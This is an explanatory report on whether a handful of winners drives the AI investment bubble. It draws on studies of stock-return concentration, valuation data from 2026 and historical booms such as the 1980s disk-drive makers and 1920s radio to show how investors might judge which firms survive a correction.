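# Whether a few winners drive the AI investment bubble, and how investors identify firms likely to survive a correction

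## What is an AI bubble, and what would it mean for a firm to survive one?

An AI bubble would be a period in which investors push the prices of companies connected with artificial intelligence well above what those companies' later earnings justify. In June 2026, analysts expected five American companies (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's owner, Alphabet) to spend $755 billion that year on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, 83% more than in 2025, according to 赵, in *高盛：盈利驱动而非估值泡沫，美股上涨有基本面支撑*, a Chinese news report on an article by Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs. Many investors expect AI to enrich a handful of companies and a fall in share prices to ruin many of the rest. Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by a bubble, a winner and a survivor.

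### Bubbles and corrections

Economists disagree about what a bubble is. Robert Shiller defines it as a situation in which news of rising prices excites investors, the excitement spreads from person to person, and more and more people buy, partly out of envy, despite doubts about what the investment is really worth. Eugene Fama defines it as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and he doubts that anyone can predict such declines. An observer can therefore identify a bubble by Shiller's definition while prices are still rising, without being able to forecast the fall as Fama's definition requires.

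Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested this disagreement in *Bubbles for Fama*. They looked for every American industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the wider market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases, and in 21 of them the shares then fell by 40% or more within two years. Some of the others kept climbing. Health stocks, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three more years. Average returns after a run-up roughly matched the market's. Even the industries that crashed took six months on average to reach their peak, and gained another 30% on the way, so people who sell at the first warning often sell too early. Because a steep rise makes a crash much more likely but not certain, people usually keep arguing over whether a bubble exists until it ends.

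Analysts can't know a company's future earnings, so they use forecasts. They usually judge share prices by the price-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by a year's profit per share. In the first months of 2026, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, rose by about 10% while forecasts of its companies' profits rose by 15%. The ratio of price to forecast profit fell from 22 to 21, and Snider, in the article that 赵 summarizes, concluded that profits rather than speculation were lifting the market. But a modest ratio can mislead if the profits will not last. If a chip supplier earns $10 a share during a building boom and its shares cost $210, they trade at 21 times earnings. If profit halves when the building slows, the same $210 is 42 times earnings. Times of Oman's *Goldman Sachs sees no valuation bubble in technology* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Goldman's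 analysts saw no valuation bubble in technology shares but warned of this danger, which they called a possible "earnings bubble".

Goldman also compared the rise in the value of AI-related companies with what AI might earn. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their value grew by about $27 trillion. The bank's baseline estimate was that AI's productivity gains would bring owners of American capital extra income with a present value of about $9 trillion, according to 赵, in *高盛再谈AI热潮现状*. Counting only the companies most purely devoted to AI reduces the rise to about $14 trillion, still well above the baseline. To close the gap, an investor has to assume faster adoption, bigger productivity gains, a larger American share of the world's AI income, or winners that keep unusually high profits for a long time. None of these assumptions is absurd, and investors can reasonably disagree about whether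 the rise is justified.

A correction is much easier to identify than a bubble. It is a fall of at least 10% in a share index from its recent high, and a bear market is a fall of 20% or more, according to *Key Terms for Tough Times*, a glossary from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. Some news reports, however, reserve "correction" for a 20% fall. A correction can happen without a bubble. Writing about the sell-off of autumn 2026, Croucher (2026) points out in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that a lasting repricing and a passing panic look the same while they are happening.

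Investors, economists and executives disagreed in 2026 about whether AI was in a bubble. The hedge fund founder Ken Griffin said in October that it was, according to TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (2026). The fund manager Owen Lamont had said no in January but put the chance at 70% in November, mainly because American companies had stopped buying back shares and begun issuing new ones, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*. The research firm Capital Economics saw the late stages of a bubble, and its best guess was that it would start to burst in 2027, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* (2026). Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, used language models to score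 170 years of financial journalism for signs of speculation and put the chance of a bubble at 97%. Two alternative models in the same study gave only about 40%, as Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) notes, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of model. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, denied in April that there was a bubble, "at least for Amazon", according to Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*. Jon Gray, president of the investment firm Blackstone, expected some start-ups and infrastructure builders to disappoint but said in November that the negativity had "gone too far", according to The Transcript (2026), in *High Alert*. In Bank of America's October poll of fund managers, about 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not, according to 金融界's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报* (2026).

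### The three layers of the industry

AI companies fall roughly into three layers, and money passes down through them. Application firms sell software for a particular task and run it on AI models made mostly by other companies. Harvey sells software to lawyers, and Sierra sells automated customer service. Model developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train general AI models and sell access to them; investors often call this the platform layer. Infrastructure firms supply chips, data centers, cloud computing or power. Nvidia designs AI chips, and CoreWeave rents them out. When a law firm pays Harvey, Harvey pays a model developer for its use of the model, and the developer pays a cloud company for computing time on chips the cloud company has already paid for.

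That order of payment matters because chipmakers collect their money before anyone knows how much the lawyers and other final customers will spend. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* lists chipmakers, model developers and some heavy users as having gained so far, and leaves open whether the companies that pay to deploy AI will gain too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a similar test in January 2026. In his view, a telltale sign of a bubble would be that people talked only about technology firms and never about, say, a drug that AI had helped bring to market.

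Infrastructure firms differ greatly in strength. The very large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, have other profitable businesses to support them. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, which they often buy with borrowed money. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained of "unsustainable silliness" among new neoclouds that promised enormous amounts of computing without, in his view, the revenue or buyers to support it.

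Google, Microsoft and Amazon span all three layers. Each rents out computing, trains its own models and sells finished AI products. Anthropic also works in more than one layer, since its programming tool, Claude Code, competes with the products of application firms. A company that spans layers can fail in one and still earn money in another. Google could fail to sell any legal assistants and still earn money by renting computing to the developers whose models run other companies' assistants, while Harvey has no such second source of income.

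### What "driven by a few winners" can mean

People who say that a few winners drive the AI boom may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Some mean that, once the boom is over, a few firms will turn out to have supplied most of the gains. The investor Griffin had this in mind in October when, looking back at the dot-com era, Griffin described the companies that come through a bubble as "the market leaders for decades to come" and regretted selling Amazon. Researchers measure such gains as net wealth creation, the dollars that shareholders gained from a stock beyond what Treasury bills (short-term US government debt) would have paid. Gains can be just as lopsided in a market that never had a bubble. Knowing that one firm in a hundred will make up for all the rest also doesn't tell an investor which one to buy.

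Others say that a few firms account for most of the current rise in prices. Anyone can check this against index data. According to 赵, the ten largest companies made up 41% of the S&P 500's value by June 2026, though a large share of the index is not quite the same as a large share of the rise. A large share also doesn't show that prices are too high, because we would expect these firms' shares to lead if they also account for most of the growth in profits.

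Only the remaining claim, that investors pay for many firms as if each would be the winner, is directly about overpricing. Imagine ten start-ups competing for a market that will be worth $100 billion to one of them and nothing to the other nine. If their chances are equal, and leaving aside interest and risk, each is worth $10 billion. If the backers of each start-up instead believe it has a 30% chance, they will pay $30 billion for it, and the ten together will cost $300 billion. No single price looks unreasonable, so only someone who adds up all ten can see the error. The winner's backers still more than triple their money, but investors as a group lose two thirds of what they put in.

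### What counts as survival

Survival can mean that a firm keeps operating, that its shareholders recover their money, or that its assets and technology stay in use under other owners after the firm disappears. A customer signing a three-year contract cares mostly about whether the firm will keep operating, while a pension fund cares about recovering its money.

Nvidia briefly showed the difference in November 2026. It reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure of a year earlier, but its shares fell by 23% that same week, according to Croucher. The fall was partly due to its chief executive's resignation, and the shares jumped when the board reversed the resignation. Still, anyone who bought at the start of that week and sold at the end lost almost a quarter of their money, even though the company's sales had doubled. Deeper falls are much harder to recover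 from. After a 23% fall, a share must rise by about 30% to regain its old price, and after an 80% fall, it must rise by 400%.

Shareholders can also lose money permanently even if the firm survives. A company short of cash may sell new shares at a low price, which reduces existing shareholders' stake. Or it may go through a bankruptcy in which its lenders take over the business and the old shares become worthless, while customers notice little change.

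Many of the companies that built networks during the late-1990s telecom boom went bankrupt, but demand eventually caught up and the networks were used. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, says the biotechnology start-ups of the 1990s lost money as a group but produced a couple of life-saving drugs. In what economists call a shakeout, the number of firms in a new industry falls sharply while its output keeps growing. AI could likewise become more widely used every year while most of today's AI companies disappear.

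### How a fall in share prices reaches a company

When a company's share price falls, its shareholders lose money but the company loses no cash. It can usually wait out the fall if it has no debt coming due and has positive free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus spending on buildings and equipment. Firms that need outside money, as many AI firms do, are less able to wait. Analysts describe a loss-making company by its burn rate, the cash it loses per month or quarter, and its runway, the time its cash will last at that rate. A start-up with $300 million in the bank that loses $25 million a month has a runway of twelve months.

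Such a start-up normally plans to sell new shares before the year is out. If it wants another $300 million and investors value it at $3 billion before the sale, it gives up about 9% of the enlarged company. If they value it at $300 million, it gives up half, and in a bad enough market nobody buys. Mathis (2026) reports in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* that the Australian data center company Firmus pulled back from a planned share offering in October 2026. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) described what might follow for the industry, with venture investors demanding a clearer path to profit and AI companies shrinking and raising their prices. Large companies sell new shares too. Alphabet and Meta switched in 2026 from buying back shares to issuing them, and Meta announced plans to raise nearly $98 billion, according to Lichtenberg.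 But if investors refuse to buy, Meta still has income from its advertising business.

Debt is more dangerous because a company that borrowed to buy chips must repay the loan when it falls due or refinance it with a new one. Shareholders absorb losses before lenders do, so when share prices fall, lenders see less protection and charge more interest or refuse to lend. The price of a credit default swap, which insures against a borrower's default, indicates how worried lenders are. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the usual sequence in 2025: builders of railways or fiber networks borrow too much, demand fails to arrive for a couple of years, and many of them go out of business. Croucher reports that the European Central Bank found free cash flow had turned negative in 2026 for most American hyperscalers, which increasingly borrow to cover the shortfall.

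A hyperscaler in that position can spend less. Its suppliers then lose sales, so even an infrastructure firm without debt can get into trouble. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey, 52% of fund managers expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026). Cuts can also start with the final customers, regardless of share prices. Axios reports that Uber capped its employees' use of AI after spending its annual Claude Code budget in four months.

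Circular financing makes this worse. In these deals, a supplier invests in its customers, lends to them or guarantees their debt, and they then buy from it. When the supplier only lends, the older term is vendor financing. Nvidia has invested in some of its customers and backed their data center loans. If one of them fails, Nvidia can lose both its investment and future orders, and may have to cover the loan.

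A stronger firm may also buy a weakened one. A company with only a few months of funding left and no willing investors has little bargaining power, so a rival with cash can offer far less than the company's last valuation. The product often continues and some of the staff keep their jobs, but people who bought shares at the old price lose money, some more than others. Start-up investors commonly hold shares that entitle them to their money back before other shareholders, so a low enough price can leave founders and employees with nothing, even if customers still use the product every day.

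## How few companies account for the gains?

Most U.S. stocks return less than Treasury bills, whether or not there is a bubble. In *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (2026), Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, studied 29,754 U.S. common stocks that traded between 1926 and 2025. He calculated the return from holding each stock for as long as it was listed during that period and reinvesting the dividends. The median stock lost 6.9%, but the average return was above 30,000% because a small number of stocks gained so much.

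### A century of American shares

Percentage returns give a small company as much weight as a large one, so Bessembinder also calculated each firm's net wealth creation in dollars. If investors hold $100 million of a company's shares for a year and gain $2 million, when Treasury bills would have earned them $4 million, the company's net wealth creation is minus $2 million.

By this measure, American companies created about $91 trillion over the century. Of the 29,081 firms that issued the stocks, 59% reduced their shareholders' wealth, by a total of $10.7 trillion. Another 37% created just enough to offset those losses. The remaining 1,082 firms, or 3.7%, account for the whole net gain, and 46 firms account for half of it. Two firms account for a tenth, according to the journalist Powell, who writes for a company that sells index portfolios. Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together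 account for 21.4%.

More than 10,000 firms outside the top 4% also beat Treasury bills, but their gains only offset the losses of the remaining firms. People often summarize such results as "4% of companies made all the money", which is a little misleading because it leaves out these smaller winners.

Other countries show the same pattern. In *Long-Term Shareholder Returns*, Bessembinder, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined more than 64,000 stocks worldwide from 1990 to 2020. The best 2.4% of firms accounted for all of the $75.7 trillion in net wealth creation. Outside the United States, the best 1.4% accounted for all net wealth creation. The data end almost two years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't be the main reason so few companies account for the gains.

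Concentration has nevertheless increased sharply in recent years, as Bessembinder's figures for different periods show:

| Period | Listed firms | Net wealth creation | Firms that account for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926–2016 | 25,383 | $42.6 trillion | 89 |
| 1926–2025 | 29,081 | $91.0 trillion | 46 |
| 2017–2025 | 7,820 | $48.4 trillion | 13 |

The counts of 89 firms and 13 differ partly because the periods differ in length. Several generations of leading companies share the gains of 91 years, while only one or two share the gains of nine. The full century is longer still, yet its count is lower than the count to 2016, because shareholders gained more dollars in the last nine years than in the 91 before them, and a few very large companies supplied much of the recent gain. Nvidia alone accounts for 9.3% of net wealth creation since 2016. Exxon Mobil, the leader in the data to 2016, had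 2.9%.

The study values these companies at their December 2025 share prices. Nvidia's 9.3% is worth about $4.5 trillion, mostly from a rise in the price of shares that investors still hold. If that price fell by half, roughly half of this wealth would disappear. Bessembinder's figures therefore show who had gained by the end of 2025, but not whether those gains were justified.

An industry can create a lot of wealth in total without its typical company doing well. *Wealth Creation in the U.S. Public Stock Markets 1926 to 2019* (Bessembinder, 2020) found that technology firms had created $9.0 trillion in wealth, more than any other industry. But telecommunications, energy and health care stood out for creating more wealth than the number of companies in them would suggest.

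### How compounding produces a few winners

A few stocks would end up with most of the gains even if no company were better than any other. A share can lose at most 100% of its value but can multiply many times over, and gains and losses compound from year to year. In Bessembinder's example, which Powell retells, a stock rises or falls by 10% each year. After two years, it is up 21% if it rose twice, down 19% if it fell twice, and down 1% if it rose once and fell once. The average return across the four possible sequences is zero, but three of them end in a loss.

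Larger swings and more years make the effect much stronger. Take 1,024 stocks that each start at $1. Every year, each stock is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.6 or by 0.6, so it gains 10% a year on average. If luck follows the odds exactly, the stocks end up like this after ten years:

| Good years out of ten | Number of stocks | Final value of each | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
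| 10 | 1 | $109.95 | 4% |
| 9 | 10 | $41.23 | 16% |
| 8 | 45 | $15.46 | 26% |
| 7 | 120 | $5.80 | 26% |
| 6 | 210 | $2.17 | 17% |
| 5 | 252 | $0.82 | 8% |
| 4 or fewer | 386 | $0.31 or less | 3% |

The average stock has grown about 2.6-fold, which is 1.1 to the tenth power. The median stock had five good years and five bad ones. Each pair of a good and a bad year multiplies its price by 1.6 × 0.6, or 0.96, so five pairs turn $1 into $0.82, a loss of 18%. The 56 stocks with at least eight good years make up 5.5% of the stocks and about 46% of the total value. If we count gains as Bessembinder does, and assume that Treasury bills pay nothing, 15% of the stocks account for the entire net gain.

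Every stock started with the same price and the same prospects, so there was no bubble. After twenty years, the average stock price had grown 6.7-fold, while the median had fallen by a third. Only luck set the best companies apart, though an observer who saw only the final prices might look for some other trait they shared.

Real companies do differ, and small differences in annual return compound too. The tobacco company Altria returned 16.5% a year over the full century, more than any other stock that lasted as long, and turned $1 into $4.4 million. Vulcan Materials, which sells sand and gravel, returned 14.0% a year and turned $1 into about $500,000. Altria's advantage of 2.5 percentage points a year produced almost nine times as much money.

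Lopsided returns come partly from compounding and partly from the very large gains that a few stocks make even within a single month, according to the abstract of Bessembinder's 2018 study, which Evidence Investor reproduces. Compounding doesn't explain why concentration has risen so quickly since 2017, and Bessembinder doesn't endorse any particular explanation. He leaves open whether AI will increase concentration or help a larger number of specialized firms do well.

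### How concentrated the AI boom is

The largest companies make up a larger share of the American market than they did in the dot-com era. At the end of June 2026, the top ten held about 38% of the S&P 500's value, about ten percentage points more than the dot-com leaders, according to Chase's *The 'Magnificent Seven' effect* (2026). Goldman Sachs's estimate was slightly higher. By early November, Nvidia made up about 8% of the index, and Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla another 15%, according to 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese report on a Bloomberg analysis.

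These counts leave out smaller AI companies and may include large firms that have little to do with AI. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, the market analyst Bianco (2026) instead counted 41 AI-related companies, using a list by Michael Cembalest, a strategist at J.P. Morgan. They made up 48.7% of the index in October. Bianco found that, at the peaks of earlier booms, only nineteenth-century railroads had reached a larger share. But he took those earlier peaks from a bank's chart and replaced the chart's narrower group of companies with Cembalest's list, which includes eight electric utilities and four equipment makers. The high ranking therefore depends partly on which companies he counted.

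Ten AI-related companies supplied more than half of the nearly $32 trillion that the S&P 500 gained in value between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and November 3, 2026, 凤凰网 reports. Since January 2024, 42 AI-related stocks have supplied 67% of the index's return, 58% of its earnings growth and 81% of the rise in spending on long-lived assets and research, according to JPMorgan Asset Management calculations reported in Mon Guide Finance's *Wall Street : 42 valeurs d'IA portent les deux tiers de la hausse* (2026).

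Ten companies accounted for half of the gains over four years. That concentration is extreme by the standards of the last century, but close to what Bessembinder found for 2017 to 2025, when 13 firms accounted for half. Both periods include the rise of companies such as Nvidia after 2022, so the two results overlap. Still, the AI boom seems to have continued an existing trend. From 2017 to 2019, well before ChatGPT, five firms supplied 22% of American net wealth creation.

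On September 25, 2026, the S&P 500 was within 1% of its record, but nearly 60% of its companies traded more than 20% below their own records, Mon Guide Finance reports. Only about 30% of the companies had beaten the index over the previous three years, one of the lowest shares since 1991.

The giants can pull the index down in the same way. In October 2026 the S&P 500 fell by about 1%, while a version that gives every company the same weight rose by about 5%. Sohn (2026) notes in *How the AI Giants Made the Stock Market Look Weaker* that this was the widest gap since April 2009. If a company worth $3 trillion loses 10% of its value, ten companies worth $30 billion each would have to double in value to offset the loss.

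The leaders also change within a boom. From 2022 to 2025, hyperscalers returned roughly three times as much as the S&P 500, but in the first eight months of 2026 they did worse than both the technology sector and the rest of the market, according to Cembalest's *Rear Window* (2026). An investor who correctly predicted in January that AI shares would lead the market could still have chosen the wrong ones.

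New money has gone to very few companies as well. SpaceX, which has an AI business alongside its rockets, raised $86.2 billion when it went public in 2026, 凤凰网 reports. Anthropic followed in November with a base offering of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Together they raised about $167 billion, compared with the $195 billion that 622 companies raised on American exchanges in 2021, the busiest year for new listings until then. OpenAI has also filed confidentially and hopes to list as early as 2027. These are all public share sales, so they don't show how venture investors divide their money among private start-ups. However, two model developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are now competing with every other new company for the same pool of money.

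### When concentration would show overpricing

The concentration of gains doesn't show that AI shares are overpriced. In the 1,024-stock example, 5.5% of the stocks ended up with almost half the value even though every price was fair at the start. Concentration is evidence of a bubble only if prices have risen more than earnings, or if the earnings won't last.

In November 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) found that Big Tech made up 31.1% of the S&P 500's value but only 20.8% of its earnings, according to Hamid, in *ECB warns that Big Tech's valuation to earnings gap raises serious valuation concerns*. Investors therefore paid about 1.7 times as much for a dollar of Big Tech's profit as for a dollar of profit elsewhere in the index.

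A premium of that size can be reasonable if profits grow fast enough. If the premium disappeared over ten years, Big Tech's profits would have to grow 5% to 6% a year faster than the other companies' for both sets of shareholders to do equally well, leaving dividends aside. If it disappeared over five years, the difference would have to be about 11% a year. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2025* (2025) explained the premium in fairly reassuring terms, contrasting the hyperscalers, which had high profit margins, fast-growing earnings and little debt, with the unprofitable companies that investors overpriced in the dot-com boom.

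Since then, profits have mostly kept up with prices. AdvisorAnalyst's *'Smothering Heights'* (2026) reports that the S&P 500's ratio of price to forecast earnings rose by only about 3% in 2025 and fell in the first months of 2026. Cembalest found, according to Mon Guide Finance, that forecast earnings in the index's technology sector have grown by more than its shares have returned since the start of 2024, so investors now pay less for each dollar of expected profit than they did then. Actual earnings at the 55 companies in the index that supply the AI industry have more than quadrupled since March 2023.

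The 42 AI stocks in JPMorgan's figures supplied 67% of the return but only 58% of the earnings growth. A gap like this can arise even if investors don't change how they value a dollar of profit. If AI companies trade at 30 times earnings and the others at 20 times, an extra dollar of profit adds $30 to an AI company's value and $20 to another company's. AI companies with 58% of the extra profit would then supply about 67% of the rise in value. The gap could therefore reflect a premium that investors were already paying in 2024.

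The more serious doubts concern earnings, because part of their recent growth comes from the rising value of Anthropic and OpenAI. If a company owns a tenth of a start-up, and investors raise the start-up's value from $100 billion to $200 billion, the company can record a $10 billion profit without selling anything. Cembalest found that such gains made up an unusually large share of S&P 500 earnings in 2026. In *U.S. earnings are exceptional. Stocks are playing catch-up*, Gupta and Roberts (2026) put earnings growth in the latest reporting season at nearly 52%, but only about 32% without one-time investment gains at two large companies.

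Gains of this kind can make shares look cheaper than they are. A share that costs $100 and earned $4 last year trades at 25 times earnings. If earnings grow by 52% and the price stays the same, the ratio falls to about 16. At 32% growth, it falls only to about 19. So some of the profit that seems to justify high AI valuations comes from those same valuations, and it would turn into losses if they fell. The problem is smaller for ratios based on forecast earnings if analysts leave such gains out.

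Accounting rules also bring profits forward during a building boom. Suppose a chipmaker spends $15,000 to make a chip and sells it to a cloud company for $50,000. The chipmaker records a profit of $35,000 at once. The cloud company spreads its cost over five years, so it records an expense of only $10,000 in the first. Their combined profit rises by $25,000 that year, even if nobody has yet paid to use the chip, and the chip reduces it by $10,000 in each of the next four years. As long as purchases keep growing, new sales hide the old costs. Hyperscalers' spending on long-lived assets and research rose from $460 billion in 2024 to $870 billion in the twelve months before September 2026, and Cembalest thinks earnings growth across the index depends heavily on this spending.

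The ECB had become more worried by then. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warned that AI valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". A year earlier, the ECB had praised the companies for having little debt, but their industry was now borrowing more and more, and circular financing made real customer demand hard to judge. The bank also said that "extreme market concentration" made a sudden fall in prices more likely, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). Concentration is a danger even when shares are fairly priced, because when half of an index depends on one technology, bad news about that technology can hurt all of the index's investors at once.

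Whether the suppliers' earnings last depends on whether their customers profit from AI, and the evidence that they do is weak so far. JPMorgan sorted other companies in the S&P 500 by how much they use AI. Since March 2023, earnings have risen by about 25% at the heaviest users and about 30% at moderate users, and fallen slightly at the lightest users, Mon Guide Finance reports. Chase found that analysts also expected higher profit margins over the next year at companies that use AI (19.5%) than at those that don't (12.5%). But profitable companies can more easily afford AI, so high margins may lead to AI use rather than result from it. The heaviest users also haven't done better than moderate ones, as we would expect if AI were raising profits. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, concluded in October 2026 that AI had brought no financial payoff to American companies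 outside the technology industry, according to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026).

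## Can hopes for a few winners overprice a whole industry?

Investors can pay too much for an industry even if its technology succeeds and none of its companies looks expensive. That happened with the ten start-ups competing for a market worth $100 billion to a single winner. Each start-up's backers assumed it had a 30% chance of winning, and together the backers lost two thirds of their money.

### Adding up the chances

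Each estimate in that example is plausible by itself, since a company with good engineers and a head start may well have a 30% chance against nine rivals. But only one company can win, so the ten chances can't add up to more than 100%, and here they add up to 300%. In a market with several winners, we can do the same check by adding up the share of the market's profits that investors expect each company to take.

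Overpricing can also appear without anyone becoming more optimistic. Four evenly matched companies in this market are worth $25 billion each. If six more enter, each company's fair value drops to $10 billion, and investors who keep paying $25 billion are overpaying because they haven't reacted to the newcomers. High prices encourage entry by making it easy for founders to raise money.

*Short-Term America Revisited?*, Gompers and Lerner's 2003 study of booms and busts in venture capital, describes an extreme form of this mistake, in which investors in some booms seem to price each firm "as if they were the sole firm active in a sector". In the example, each company would then cost $100 billion. Investors together would lose 90%, and even the winner's backers would only break even. Competition can also make the winner less valuable. If price cuts reduce its value from $100 billion to $60 billion,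 investors who correctly gave each company a 10% chance of winning, but didn't account for the price cuts, still lose 40% as a group.

### The disk-drive makers

The classic case is the hard disk industry of the early 1980s, when disks became cheap enough for small computers. Most of the new companies made sealed disks called Winchester drives. According to the investment blog Novel Investor, analysts in 1979 expected sales to computer makers to grow from $27 million in 1978 to $700 million in 1983, and a year later they raised the forecast to $1.1 billion. Sales exceeded both forecasts, reaching $1.3 billion by Gompers and Lerner's figures.

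Venture capitalists backed 43 makers of these drives between 1977 and 1984. Gompers and Lerner, who cover only the early 1980s, count 19 makers and date two thirds of the investments to 1982 and 1983, when shares in computer hardware firms were soaring. The industry had more than 70 competitors at its peak.

By the middle of 1983, twelve of the venture-backed makers had gone public and were together worth $5.4 billion. Their combined earnings were about $100 million, so investors were paying 54 times earnings. A quarter of those earnings was interest income rather than profit from selling drives, and without it the ratio was about 70.

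In *Capital Market Myopia*, Stevenson and Sahlman blamed the episode on investors who ignored what their separate decisions added up to. Using industry forecasts from 1983 and generous assumptions, they valued the whole industry at roughly $5 billion, according to Novel Investor. The twelve listed companies alone were priced slightly above that, even though the industry included dozens of other competitors. By the end of 1984, the twelve were worth $1.5 billion, a fall of 72%.

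Profits were disappointing even though sales met expectations. Each new company tried to stand out with a new feature or technology, which the others had to match, and this raised research and manufacturing costs for all of them. Many of their customers were also at risk of failing, so a drive maker that won a contract with a computer company couldn't count on a second order.

Stevenson and Sahlman argue that investors should have foreseen this because the necessary data were available before prices fell. They think many buyers knew that prices made little sense and counted on selling to a "greater fool" who would pay more. Their study appeared in 1985, when the mistake was easier to see, but Gompers and Lerner report that people questioned the scale of the investment while it was happening. Investors could also have counted the 70 competitors at the time.

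The disk drive industry did well. *Capital Market Excesses and Competitive Strength* (Bygrave, Lange and colleagues, 2000) returned to it fifteen years later and found that only a handful of the start-ups had survived, but those few and IBM dominated the world market. People who bought the whole group in 1983 because they expected disk drives to become essential to computing were right, but they lost most of their money within eighteen months.

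Picking the best company would have been hard too, because the leaders kept changing as drives became smaller. Christensen writes in *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* that established makers listened closely to their largest customers and overlooked new markets for smaller drives. Quantum, one of the most successful makers of 8-inch drives, almost entirely missed the 5.25-inch generation and survived only by rebuilding itself around a subsidiary's 3.5-inch product. The Scottish start-up Rodime pioneered the 3.5-inch drive and reached sales of more than $100 million, but left the market in 1991. Seagate probably survived because it bought a rival's disk-drive business in 1989.

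Gompers and Lerner found similar crowding elsewhere. In the early 1990s, venture capitalists sometimes backed dozens of biotechnology firms pursuing similar approaches to the same disease, and in the late 1990s they backed nine internet suppliers of pet food. Crowding can hurt innovation as well as investors. Venture capital usually leads to more patents, but Gompers and Lerner estimate that this effect was about 15% weaker in the industries and years with the heaviest funding, partly because so many firms duplicated each other's research.

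### Why the mistakes don't cancel out

Cornell and Damodaran (2020) explain in *The Big Market Delusion* why companies in a large new market are often overpriced as a group. Founders and venture capitalists are overconfident about their chances of dominating the market, so their errors don't cancel out as they might if some investors were too hopeful and others too gloomy. A correction follows when the profits fall short.

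People choose whether to become founders, and that choice alone can make founders too optimistic as a group. Suppose twenty people consider starting a company, and half overestimate their chances while the other half underestimate them by the same amount. If the ten pessimists stay out, the ten who go ahead are too optimistic on average, even though the original twenty were not. The same happens among investors, because each start-up raises money from the people who like it most. Someone who thinks all ten companies are too expensive can decline to invest but can't easily bet against them while they are private.

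Cornell and Damodaran illustrate the argument with three markets: online retail in the 1990s, where the correction was over; online advertising, where the process was under way; and cannabis, where it was just beginning. These chosen examples help explain the process, but we can't tell from three cases how often big markets end this way.

Damodaran has since applied the idea to AI. According to Top Traders Unplugged's *We're Not Asking the Right Questions on AI*, he thinks investors could be right that AI will change the world and still be wrong about every company they buy because of it. Since most of the money will come from businesses rather than consumers, he wants investors to ask what those businesses will pay. He expects optimism to fade once companies report real numbers.

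Damodaran also thinks people misremember past winners. In Excess Returns' *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon*, he rejects the idea that Amazon was an obvious choice in 1999. He says investors who believe it was regret missing it, fear missing the next one, and then pay almost any price for a candidate, such as SpaceX at $2 trillion. A few stocks may have produced most of the market's past gains, and investors who know this may overpay for every company that could become one of them.

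### Which technologies attract bubbles

Most accounts of bubbles start from famous crashes, which makes it hard to tell what caused them, because many technologies that never had a bubble may have had equally exciting stories behind them. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore began with 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970 and asked which of them led to a boom and bust in share prices. Radio did, as did television and the telephone to a lesser degree. Polyester, the laser and insulin did not, although insulin transformed the treatment of sick children.

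They conclude that four conditions make a bubble more likely. Investors are unsure how anyone will make money from the technology, and they can buy shares in pure plays, companies that depend heavily on it. A story leads many people to expect the same bright future, and there are plenty of inexperienced investors to believe it.

Radio met all of these conditions. In the early 1920s anyone could hear that it worked, but nobody knew whether the profits would come from broadcasting, receivers or transmission equipment. Department stores ran stations to attract shoppers, and RCA broadcast programs so that people would buy its radio sets. Investors could each buy a company that fit their own theory of where the profits would come from, so their disagreement raised prices across the whole sector.

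Overpricing needs both a large prize and many companies that could plausibly win it, so the hope of one huge winner is less dangerous when everyone knows who the winner is. For example, once the US Supreme Court had upheld Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents, investors had little reason to back rival inventors, even though Bell's company had not yet settled on a way to make money.

How easily people can buy shares also matters. Charles Brush's electric street lamps amazed people in both Cleveland and London around 1880, but only London had a bubble in electrical shares. In Cleveland, a small circle of wealthy business people funded Brush's company and mostly held on to their shares. In London, the stock exchange gave buyers up to two weeks to pay, so they could buy shares they couldn't afford and sell them before payment was due. British electrical companies with a combined £9 million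 of authorized capital registered in the first five months of 1882. Shares in the British Brush company then lost £600,000 of their value in three days.

Goldfarb and Kirsch claim only that these conditions raise the odds of a bubble. They tested the framework on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and liquid crystal displays, and they discuss several older ones that should have produced bubbles but didn't. Their finding that novices and stories accompany bubbles is partly a matter of definition, because they call a boom and bust a bubble only if many new investors arrived and a clear story circulated. A comparison such as Cleveland and London is better evidence because the technology was the same in both cities.

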